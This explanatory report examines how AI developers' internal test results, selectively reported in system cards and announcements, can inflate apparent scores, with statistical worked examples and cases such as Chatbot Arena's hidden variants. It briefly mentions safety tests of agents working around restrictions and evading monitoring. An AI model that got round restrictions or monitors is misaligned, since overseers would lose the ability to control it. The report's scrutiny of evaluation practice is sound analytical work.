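# Developers' internal test results as evidence for releasing AI systems

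## What is a developer's internal test history, and who relies on it?

Companies that build artificial intelligence models test them before release. Some tests measure what a model can do, such as writing software, answering medical questions or finding flaws in computer systems. Others measure how it behaves, such as whether it helps with a dangerous request, invents facts or works around a restriction. When the model comes out, the developer usually publishes a system card, a document that reports test results and safety measures. Most of those results come from the developer's own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, which runs to more than 190 pages, states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house.

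Even a card that long includes only a selection of the developer's test results. The full test history covers every test the company ran on the system and its earlier versions, including the failed, repeated and abandoned ones. Outsiders rarely if ever see all of it, yet many have to act on it. A reviewer is anyone who must judge from the record whether a system may be released or used, such as a company committee, an outside auditor, a regulator or a buyer. How much a reviewer can conclude depends on how the results reached them.

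### From a run to a headline

During training, a developer saves many copies of a model, known as checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"), and releases one of them. It also keeps variants. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version without safeguards to see what the model could do if it did not refuse. Models also keep changing after release. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, compared versions of its model GPT-5 dated August 15 and October 3 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. The gap is small and may be partly noise, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing which version was tested.

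A run is one execution of a test on one version of a model with one test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, time limits, number of attempts and scoring rules. Engineers often call the setup a harness. Elicitation is the testers' effort to bring out the model's best performance.

The number of runs grows quickly. In one of the Opus 5 tests, Anthropic gave the model RNA sequences with measured scores and asked it to predict the scores of other sequences and to design new ones that would score higher. Anthropic ran the test eight times with a limit of two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. It then ran the test eight more times with 24 hours, two million tokens and the graded reports of eight earlier attempts by another model. Each run produced two measures of prediction and two of design, so one test of one version gave 64 numbers from 16 runs.

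A developer starts selecting its evidence when it decides which tests to run. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 did not exceed the company's stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, in chemical and biological risk. It therefore ran only automated tests in that area, skipping expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw dangerous help out of the model, and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people at a task. Anthropic explained this choice in the card, but neither the company nor outside readers have the evidence that the skipped tests would have provided.

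In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests that precedes the decision to release a model. Early failures tend to drop out of view during this cycle, often for the good reason that the faulty version is no longer on offer, but so does the number of rounds the model needed before it passed. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results for o3 and o4-mini and determined that neither model reached the "High" risk threshold in the company's own framework. Anthropic tests several checkpoints and bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. A company's internal committee can in principle ask for any log, but in practice it presumably reads what the testing teams have written up.

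The version the committee reads about may also differ from the one users get. CNBC reported in May 2025 that OpenAI had run its risk evaluations for o1 on near-final versions. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said the later changes were too minor to cause a significant jump in ability. He conceded OpenAI had missed an opportunity to explain the difference more clearly. He may well have been right about the changes, but readers of the results could not check.

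Outside testers see less than the developer does. OpenAI said in a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave them early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. That is more access than is usual in the field, and time is often the tighter limit. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026, cut down its assessment to fit, and in the end got four. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard that describes 20 business days or more as often necessary.

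The developer then writes the system card, which leaves out most of the runs. Anthropic's stated default for Opus 5 is to report the final snapshot. For most tests, the card omits the spread across checkpoints, and it also omits any test the company preferred not to describe. Earlier cards gave only two of the four measures from the RNA test. Anthropic added the others for Opus 5 because it found them better at telling recent models apart, and it kept the old ones for its risk benchmarks. That reason is sensible, but readers of the older cards could not have known how the models compared on the missing measures. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi complained that a previous Anthropic card mentioned tests and the lessons from them without giving the results.

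Companies vary a good deal in how much they report. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) counted 16 pages on the most severe risks in OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini, compared with one page in another developer's card. Some reporting is also becoming fuller. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replaced single scores with curves that show how performance changes with the amount of reasoning the model does.

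The last step is the announcement, the only part many people read. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's note, relays the headline results from that launch: 98% on a mathematics test, 99.9% on a set of puzzles, and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws. Percentages reported this way leave out the test setup and the number of attempts. Readers have to look for those details in the card, which may not include them.

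### Published is not the same as verified

Discussions of such results mix up whether a result is internal or published, which concerns who can read it, with whether it has been verified. A result is verified if a party independent of the developer has confirmed the model version, the procedure and the score, either from the logs or by a new run. An unverified result rests on the developer's word, even if it has been published.

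A published score can be wrong. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported the model's scores on HealthBench, a public test of health advice. OpenAI replaced the scores on September 22 because a misconfiguration had affected the earlier evaluations. To its credit, it recorded the correction in a public change log, but for 19 days anyone who trusted the scores because they were published was relying on faulty figures.

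An outsider can also check a result that the public never sees. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a reporting guide from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends sending details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards to its developer or to trusted government bodies, and keeping them from the public.

Many results are only partly verified. For example, Dyno Therapeutics, which devised the RNA test with Anthropic, graded the model's outputs itself, on unpublished sequences. Its grading supports the score of each output that Anthropic sent, but it does not show which checkpoint produced the outputs or whether Anthropic sent every attempt. Nothing suggests that Anthropic held any back.

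That last gap concerns completeness. A test record is complete if nothing relevant has been left out. Even an accurate record can mislead if it is incomplete, as when a developer reports ten scores correctly but withholds ten bad ones.

OpenAI's safety evaluations hub shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether a developer's published test results are complete. OpenAI opened the web page on May 14, 2025, to share safety metrics on an ongoing basis; system cards had described them only at launch. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, visitors could look up models such as GPT-4.1 through GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) covered four kinds of test: requests for forbidden content, attempts to trick the model past its training, factual errors, and whether the model obeys the right party when instructions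 conflict. OpenAI called this a "subset" of its safety evaluations and a "snapshot", and CNBC noted its statement that it used the tests internally as "one part" of its deployment decisions.

So OpenAI was open about the hub being partial. What a visitor could not work out was how large the remainder was, or why these tests had made the cut. The second question matters more. Selective disclosure means reporting some runs and withholding others where the choice depends on the results. A company that always publishes the same four kinds of test, good or bad, is publishing in part but not selectively. The hub alone cannot show which of the two a reader is looking at. (The Canadian guide uses "selective disclosure" in a different and benign sense, for holding back details that would help an attacker or spoil a test.)

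### Two directions of interest

A developer benefits from high scores on tests of usefulness, because a model that writes better code or gives better medical answers attracts customers. It benefits from low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour, because a high score can lead to expensive safeguards, a delay or unwelcome attention. A reviewer therefore has to ask which way an error would have helped the company, and the answer varies between results in the same system card.

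Best-of-N means running N versions or attempts and reporting only the best result, which raises the reported number because luck varies from run to run. For its biological tests, Anthropic reported the highest score across the Opus 5 snapshots to estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities. This is the cautious choice when the worry is that the model is too capable, but on a coding test it would make the product look better than it is.

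Scoring rules deserve the same attention because they can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI tested Astra on 60 questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, with 80% as the threshold for concern. The model scored 63.33%, the equivalent of 38 correct answers. But it had declined to answer many of the questions fully, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as successes, the score rose to 90%, or 54 of 60. OpenAI published both scores and used the higher one as the result. A less careful developer could have accurately reported only the lower one.

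Weak elicitation also makes a system look less dangerous, because testers who do not try hard to bring out its capabilities will find little danger. OpenAI describes its own capability results as a lower bound, since better prompts, longer runs or further training could bring out more.

Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 is weaker in biology than Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. The two models were level on the automated tests, with Opus 5 slightly ahead on some. Part of the evidence that Opus 5 is weaker came from a small experiment in which each model had to plan a protein-design campaign with a 24-hour limit and a $10,000 budget. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Opus 5 had two tries at different effort settings; one produced 17 unranked designs and the other produced none. Anthropic disclosed that both tries used an early snapshot of Opus 5 and that it had not run the experiments at scale.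 The final model might have failed in the same way, but a reviewer would want to see the experiment repeated, because the low result supported the company's conclusion and came from a version it did not release.

A developer can have an interest in a test result without having distorted it. OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the top of its scale, and took on stricter controls and considerable computing costs as a result. The same result can also be both a warning sign and a selling point, as with the 100% on exploiting software flaws, which was among the headline achievements of the launch. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) describes a more general overlap, in which the firms that make and sell AI help to design the evaluations, which then serve as marketing, as a tool of governance and as evidence for or against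 regulation.

### Who reads the record, and why it has to exist

Everyone below the company committee has much less access. Government institutes and private evaluators may get a model before the public does, on terms they negotiate with the developer. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture that will give evaluators access like that of employees, which could let them see considerably more. Regulators have the published card and whatever the disclosure laws entitle them to. Buyers usually have the card and the announcement.

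Some of this layering is deliberate. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies and for developers, because a full account of a weapons test could teach readers something dangerous, and because published questions end up in the training data of later models. It still recommends that every report include at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model version and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. To illustrate uncertainty, it gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better.

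Buyers can also be misled when they compare models across system cards. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones. It takes its comparison figures for older models from recent versions of those models, and these can differ from the figures it published at launch.

A reviewer who ignores developers' tests and waits for independent ones loses evidence that nobody else can produce. Only the developer has every checkpoint, so only it can see whether a dangerous ability is rising from one to the next. It also holds the logs of each run and can test the model months before release, while there is still time to fix what it finds.

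A developer also has data that it could not easily share. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who had agreed to this use, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and counted the replies that broke OpenAI's rules. The method predicted that violations involving sexual content would rise by 40%, from the previous model's 0.05% of replies to 0.07%. OpenAI published this unfavorable result and judged the rate acceptable. For Astra, OpenAI ran a similar simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff.

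Outside testers start with much less information than the developer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined how readily Astra could evade monitoring. It was unable to complete the agent tests, in which the model carries out tasks over many steps, and said that limited time had restricted the depth of its analysis. When the model goes on sale, the developer's own test results may be the only evidence on questions that outside testing left open.

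## How does leaving out test results raise the apparent score?

Leaving out low scores raises a model's apparent score because chance puts some runs above the model's true level and others below it. A developer that publishes only the high scores will therefore tend to overstate that level. The size of the overstatement depends mainly on how noisy the test is and how many runs the developer had to choose from, and can be found with a short calculation.

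### The noise in a single score

A model's true pass rate is the share of questions it would get right if the supply of such questions were endless. A model with a true pass rate of 70% will rarely get exactly 140 questions right on a 200-question test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error of a score, which is the typical distance between the score and the true pass rate, is then √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true pass rate and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.7 and n = 200, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, and about one run in three will miss the true rate by more than that.

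Miller, who works at Anthropic, traces the noise to the choice of questions, which may or may not suit the model, and to randomness in the model's answers, which can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In his worked example, where question difficulty ranges evenly from impossible to trivial, randomness in the answers accounts for two-thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error). Rerunning the same questions can change only the answers, so scores differ less between reruns than between tests with new questions.

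### Reporting the best of N

Suppose a developer tests N versions of a model, such as the last N checkpoints from training. Their true scores vary around an average with a standard deviation of t points, the skill spread. Each observed score is the true score plus an independent error with a standard deviation of e points, the noise spread. If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, their variances add, and the observed scores have a spread of

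s = √(t² + e²)

The developer now reports the highest score. Let c(N) be the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The expected reported score is therefore

average + c(N)·s

Part of that surplus over the average is skill and part is luck, and on average they contribute in proportion to their variances. Skill accounts for t²/s² of the surplus, which puts the expected true score of the winning version at

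average + c(N)·t²/s

Subtracting the true score from the reported one leaves the inflation:

c(N)·e²/s

If versions differ by t = 2 points and a 200-question test has e = 3.2, then s is about 3.8. The highest-scoring of ten versions will score 5.8 points above the average version. Of those 5.8 points, 1.6 are real and will remain when customers use the model. The other 4.2 are luck and will, on average, disappear on a new test.

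Picking that version was reasonable, because the developer has to release one and the top scorer is most likely to be the best. The reported score is inflated because it is the same score the developer used to make the choice. If the developer tested the winner again on fresh questions and reported the new result, the expected figure would be 1.6 points above the average, which matches the real gain from choosing it. A longer test makes the choice better and the reported score more accurate. With 2,000 questions, the noise falls to about 1 point, the real gain from choosing among ten versions rises to 2.7 points, and the inflation drops to 0.7 points.

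When the versions are all equally good, t is zero and the whole surplus is luck. Suppose a developer tests a model with a true pass rate of 70% ten times, using 200 newly drawn questions each time. The best run will score about 70 + 1.54 × 3.2, or 75%. A competing model with a true pass rate of 72%, tested once, would on average appear 3 points worse, although it is 2 points better.

| Runs to choose from | c(N) | Expected best score (true rate 70%) |
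|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 72% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 75% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 76% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 78% |

The first few extra runs raise the apparent score the most. Going from one run to ten adds five points, while going from ten to a hundred adds only three more. A reviewer who learns that a developer made "several" runs and reported one therefore has reason to discount the score, even without knowing exactly how many runs there were.

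### When the runs resemble each other

The table applies when the random errors in each run's score are independent, but often they are not. Versions of a model tested on the same questions share the error that comes from which questions were drawn. This shared error raises or lowers all their scores together, so picking the best score does not exploit it. If the errors have a correlation of r, the inflation among equally good versions shrinks to c(N)·e·√(1 − r). For ten reruns on the same 200 questions, with question choice making up a third of the variance as in Miller's example, r is one-third and the expected best score is about 74% instead of 75%.

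Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, found that this correlation is easy to get wrong. They trained five variants of a small open model and tested them on 14,042 general-knowledge questions and 1,319 mathematics problems. The variants' results had a correlation of 0.90 when compared question by question, but the correlation between their final scores was only 0.46. The final score gave the two tests equal weight, so most of its chance variation came from the smaller test, on which the variants agreed less. The correlation between final scores rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole subjects in the larger test, rather than single questions, as randomly sampled. In the ten-run example, a correlation of 0.46 would leave 3.7 points of inflation and one of 0.92 would leave 1.4.

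Yang and Chen's main calculation uses 27 hidden variants, the number that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) traced to Meta before one release. Depending on how similar the variants are, 27 related ones require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. An outsider usually knows neither the number of variants nor how similar they are, so Yang and Chen also calculate how many variants could have been hidden before noise could explain a published lead, given an assumed similarity. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, only three of 394 gaps between neighbouring entries were larger than ordinary noise could explain, even assuming no hidden variants.

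A public ranking inflates the top scores even when every developer reports every result, because lucky entries tend to rank higher. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this inflation using results for 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The two entries tied for first scored 79.2%, of which an estimated 0.9 points was inflation. That is much less than the five points in the ten-run example, partly because the test is longer and all the entries were tested on the same tasks. It is still larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a test of only 50 tasks. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the inflation requires about four times as many tasks. Any selection that a developer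 makes in private adds to this inflation.

### Mixing selected runs with a published one

Averaging over several runs is the usual way to reduce noise in a score, but it works only if the developer doesn't choose which runs to include based on their scores.

In the earlier example, the model's true pass rate is 70%. Its developer has published one run of 200 questions, which scored exactly 70%. The developer has also done ten internal runs of the same size and gives the best three to a reviewer. On average, those three will score about 75%, 73% and 72%, for a combined 73.4%. The reviewer pools them with the published run and gets 72.6% from 800 answers. The usual formula gives this figure a standard error of 1.6 points, half that of a single run.

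Pooling has reduced the bias but not removed it. Three-quarters of the answers come from runs that are 3.4 points too high, so the average is 2.6 points too high. An auditor could not detect this from the pooled record. All four scores are accurately reported, and an auditor who repeated the published run would probably confirm its score. The four results also agree more closely than four unselected runs normally would, because the low scores are missing. If the developer had handed over all ten internal runs, the pooled result would have been about 70%, with a standard error of 1 point.

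The standard error is misleading because it measures only the random error left after averaging, assuming the runs are a fair sample. Adding more selected runs shrinks it without reducing the bias. Suppose the developer makes 100 internal runs and shares the best 30, and the reviewer pools them with ten published ones. The average is about 72.8%, with a standard error of 0.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 72% to 74%, which excludes the true value of 70% that the interval from four runs only just included.

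A separate mistake can make the reported error even smaller. If all four runs used the same 200 questions, the 800 answers are not independent, and Miller warns that a standard error calculated by pooling them is invalid. With the variance shares from his example, the correct standard error for four unselected runs would be about 2.3 points, compared with 1.6 from the pooled formula. Related questions can also make the simple standard error too small. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times as large. A statistician can correct the standard error from the logs, but no formula applied only to the reported runs can recover the seven runs that the developer left out.

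### A clean record on rare failures

Safety tests often count rare events, such as an agent working around a restriction. The lower the count, the safer the system looks, and the best possible count is zero.

A system that fails in 1% of trials has a 4.9% chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of getting through 300 trials without a failure. A system with a higher failure rate has an even lower chance, so testers often treat 300 trials without a failure as good evidence that the rate is below 1%.

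The reasoning fails if the developer had several batches to choose from. If the system fails in 1% of trials and the developer runs ten batches of 300, the chance that at least one batch is clean, with no failures, is 1 − (1 − 0.049)¹⁰, or about 40%. The full record of 3,000 trials would contain around 30 failures and give a good estimate of the true rate, but a reviewer who sees only the clean batch sees none of them. For a system that fails in 0.5% of trials, the chance of a clean batch is 22% with one batch and 92% with ten.

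A developer can leave out test results without meaning to hide anything, through the cycle of tests and fixes that Patricia Paskov described to NPR. If a fix works, the later batch with no failures is the right one to report. But even if the fix does nothing, repeated testing will eventually produce such a batch by chance, and a report that contains only the final batch looks the same either way. The number of earlier rounds and the failures in each would help a reviewer tell the two cases apart.

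### Other routes to a flattering selection

Running a test N times and keeping the best result is the simplest form of selection, but most of the flexibility in testing comes from other choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) classifies the choices that researchers can adjust until they like the result, from picking the model to writing the report. The paper is about research studies, but a developer testing its own product makes much the same choices, including the prompt, the settings that control randomness, the number of retries, the rules for extracting an answer and the metric. Many of these choices have large effects and no obvious default. With three options each for the prompt, model, randomness settings, retries, answer extraction and metric, a developer has 729 possible test setups, all of which it could defend.

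A developer can raise its reported score by repeating a test and stopping when the score is good. In the 200-question example, about 7% of runs reach 75% by luck, so a developer willing to make up to ten runs will get such a score about half the time. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes the equivalent in research, where someone tries one reasonable analysis after another until a result is statistically significant, then reports only that result. According to the paper, models make this easy because anyone with access can run them, look at the output and try again immediately.

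The same thing can happen within a single run if testers decide as they go how many questions to ask. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) lists increasing the sample size among the ways to tune a result. If testers compare two equally good models after each fifth of the questions and stop as soon as the gap is significant at the usual 5% level, they will wrongly conclude that one is better about 14% of the time.

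**Dropping runs as technical faults.** Test runs can break because connections time out or grading software misreads answers, and OpenAI even published misconfigured HealthBench evaluations. Developers should throw out broken runs, but they bias the results if they look for faults only when a score is low. If testers in the 200-question example inspect every run below 67% and always find a reason to discard it, they discard roughly one run in six, and the average of the rest rises to about 71%. Faults that raise the score, such as an answer key left where the model can read it, stay in the results because nobody looks for them.

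A developer can raise a model's score by giving it several attempts at each question and counting the question as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the model's chance of solving each question in one attempt is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the test, it will solve on average 50% of the questions with one attempt, 67% with two and 75% with three, with no change in its ability. The higher score can be the relevant one, for example when a programmer has automatic checks that pick out the working answer, but it shouldn't be compared with a rival's single-attempt score. On a test of dangerous capabilities, reporting only single-attempt scores may understate the danger, because an attacker can try repeatedly.

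A developer can make its model look better than its rivals by choosing which benchmarks to report. If two equally good models take ten tests, each will lead on about five by luck, and a developer that shows only its five will appear to lead on every test. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024), by the AI safety researcher Chan, points out that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o covered six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the other four, though he had no evidence that it had. He also described a benchmark on which OpenAI prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step and reported its score of 88.7% next to rivals' scores obtained without such prompting. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI disclosed its own method in the caption but did not make clear that the rivals had been tested differently.

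The choice of rival model can matter as much. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with scores that OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year earlier, although OpenAI had since released stronger versions. Opus scored lower than one of those versions on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan had both results. Chan thought Anthropic's choice was reasonable, and from his own use still considered Claude 3 slightly better. He also found that specific benchmark claims in such announcements are almost always correct, so a reader who checked each number would find few errors but would still need to ask which comparisons were missing.

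Chan's most serious example is OpenAI's test of whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of planning a biological weapon. OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect. It had treated the stages as five separate tests and made the threshold for significance five times stricter, a standard protection against chance findings. Chan argued that the stages were parts of one task, and that adding them together showed a significant effect for people with some expertise. Statisticians can disagree about the right analysis, but OpenAI's choice determined whether the model appeared to add to the risk.

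Developers often improve their prompts by trying them on the benchmark they will later report. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested a range of prompts on embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Most of the models had reported scores above their median score across these prompts. The paper stresses that the higher scores need not be deliberate, since a developer may report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

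Reporting only the highest of several scores can raise the figure both by selecting a better option and by inflating that option's score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used two search methods to find good prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions, then compared ways of reporting the result. Picking the prompt with the highest score and reporting that same score gave figures that were on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference. Some of that gap is a real improvement, because the reference is the expected score of a rule that chooses almost evenly among the shortlisted prompts, and the best prompt should beat it.

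Another method gives a better idea of the luck involved. It picked the best prompt on half of the questions, scored it on the other half, and averaged the results of ten such splits. These averages were 0.1 to 2.3 points above the reference. The two methods' scores differ by 0.7 to 0.9 points for each combination of subject and search method. This difference may slightly overstate the inflation, because half the questions are a weaker basis for choosing a prompt.

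Zhang and colleagues used separate questions for the search and for reporting. A developer that uses the same questions for both can expect more inflation, and the amount is harder to calculate. Each new prompt builds on what the developer learned from the last, so the tries no longer form a fixed set of N versions. Yang and Chen exclude this case from their correction, so a reviewer could not reliably adjust the score from the number of prompts alone, even if the developer disclosed it.

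## How much have developers' reported results been inflated where someone checked?

Outsiders have checked developers' results in two main ways. Some ran the same test on the released model and compared the scores. On one widely used science test, their scores were within about three points of the developers'. Others looked for attempts that the developer had not reported. These searches are rarer because outsiders seldom have the access they need, but the best-known one found 27 unannounced models from a single company.

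### Rerunning a science test

Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared published scores on GPQA Diamond with scores from its own runs. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology, written so that non-experts cannot easily find the answers online. Epoch used the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score (standard error) | Difference |
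|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% (2.2) | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% (3.2) | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% (3.2) | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% (2.8) | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% (2.0) | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% (2.6) | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% (2.7) | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% (2.7) | −2.7 |

Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference is 0.7 points. Mistral had not published a score for its model, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Without that model, six of seven scores are higher and the average difference is 1.1 points. None of the differences is larger than one standard error, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

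Epoch's test can detect only large overstatements by any one company, because its standard errors are two to three points and a difference has to reach about five points to be statistically significant. The test would flag a three-point overstatement about one time in five and miss a five-point overstatement slightly more than half the time. It would also usually miss the roughly four points gained in the earlier example by reporting the best of ten reruns on the same 200 questions.

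The seven self-reported scores are more informative together because the standard error of their average difference is about one point. The 95% confidence interval for that average runs from roughly −1 to +3 points. The seven companies therefore probably didn't all gain four points by picking their best run, but the typical company could have gained one or two, or a single company could have gained four while the rest gained nothing.

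Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so comparing their answers one by one would remove the error they share and reveal smaller differences. This comparison would require the developers' answers to each question as well as their total scores.

Epoch also warns that its results may not carry over to other benchmarks or to other models from the same companies. Reported scores are probably more accurate on GPQA Diamond than on most benchmarks, because anyone with access to a model can run the test, and a developer that expects outsiders to do so has good reason to report its score accurately.

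### A larger gap on a mathematics test

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch created with funding from OpenAI. No other model had solved more than 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and when Epoch tested the released model, it solved about 10% of the problems.

A gap of 15 points on a test with hundreds of problems is too large to be chance, but OpenAI and Epoch had not run the same test. OpenAI said at the announcement that it had used aggressive settings for test-time compute, the amount of computation a model may use on an answer. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used a more powerful internal harness. Epoch used a newer version of the benchmark with 290 problems, while OpenAI's result may have come from an earlier set of 180.

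The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different benchmark and had tested o3 in December, said the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday tasks.

OpenAI's December chart included a lower score, obtained with less computation, that was close to Epoch's result. A careful reader could therefore have expected about 10% from ordinary use, although most coverage repeated the 25%. Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much of the gap came from differences in the model, the computation, the harness or the problems, because OpenAI never released the version it tested in December. The 25% figure may well have been accurate for that version, but it was a poor guide to the product customers could buy.

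### A hospital algorithm

An older case, from medicine, had more serious consequences. Epic Systems, an American company that makes patient-record software, supplied hospitals with a model that estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, relying mostly on Epic's own test results.

Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so guessing would score 0.5. In an independent check published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues applied the model to the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the patients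 with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

Much of the difference probably came from how sepsis and its onset were defined. Epic had relied partly on billing codes and on when doctors started treatment, whereas Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the local tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In 2022, Epic overhauled the model, adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train the new version on their own patients' data.

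In a later Michigan study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024, the original model had an AUC of 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Both figures are correct, but a hospital buying an early-warning system needs the lower one. Late predictions are easier because doctors who suspect sepsis have already ordered tests and drugs, and the model can use those orders.

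### Searching for hidden versions on Chatbot Arena

Rerunning a test cannot show how many versions a developer tried before choosing one to report. The most detailed attempt to find this out looked at Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores that work like chess ratings. A model that leads another by 17 points would win about 52% of their contests, and one that leads by 100 points would win about 64%.

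The site also let developers test unreleased models under code names. A developer could submit several, see how each scored, and release whichever it liked. The public leaderboard showed only the scores of released models.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues analysed about two million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers. The site had removed private tests from its published data, so they also ran a program on the site between January and March 2025, which recorded 5,864 contests. The program asked each anonymous model what it was and who had trained it. They used the answers to identify 27 private models from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard and Amazon seven.

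These counts are estimates, because a model's answer about its maker can be wrong. Several models that belonged to the site's organisers answered that OpenAI or Google had trained them. The evidence for seven of the 27 models attributed to Meta, "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", is only 18 answers in total, although other models gave dozens of consistent answers. The counts could also be too low, because the researchers could not identify the makers of another 14 private models and may have missed some altogether. The period included the weeks before a major Meta release, which probably makes Meta look more unusual than it was.

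One of Meta's models then appeared in second place on the public leaderboard. The researchers could count Meta's attempts but had no access to the private models' scores, so they could not calculate how much the attempts had raised Meta's public score.

To get some idea of the effect, they submitted models from Cohere, the AI company where several of them worked. First they entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Then they entered two versions of a larger model, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

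The two identical copies scored 17 points apart, which is unremarkable because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says for this reason that the gap was no evidence of a real difference. That is true, but the researchers were using identical copies to try to show that chance alone could move a model several places. A developer that enters two identical copies and keeps the better score will gain about six points on average. The 38-point gap between the two finalists is a little more than twice its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference as well as luck.

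### How much could 27 versions add?

The researchers and the organisers disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tests many versions of a model and keeps the best. In one version of their paper, the summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 models, but the detailed description and the appendix give about 50 points from testing 20. These figures cannot come from the same simulation, since testing more models should produce a larger gain. The higher figure is presumably left over from an earlier draft.

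LMArena objected that the 100-point figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread between versions, and that this spread determined the result. LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests, with 3,000 votes for each model.

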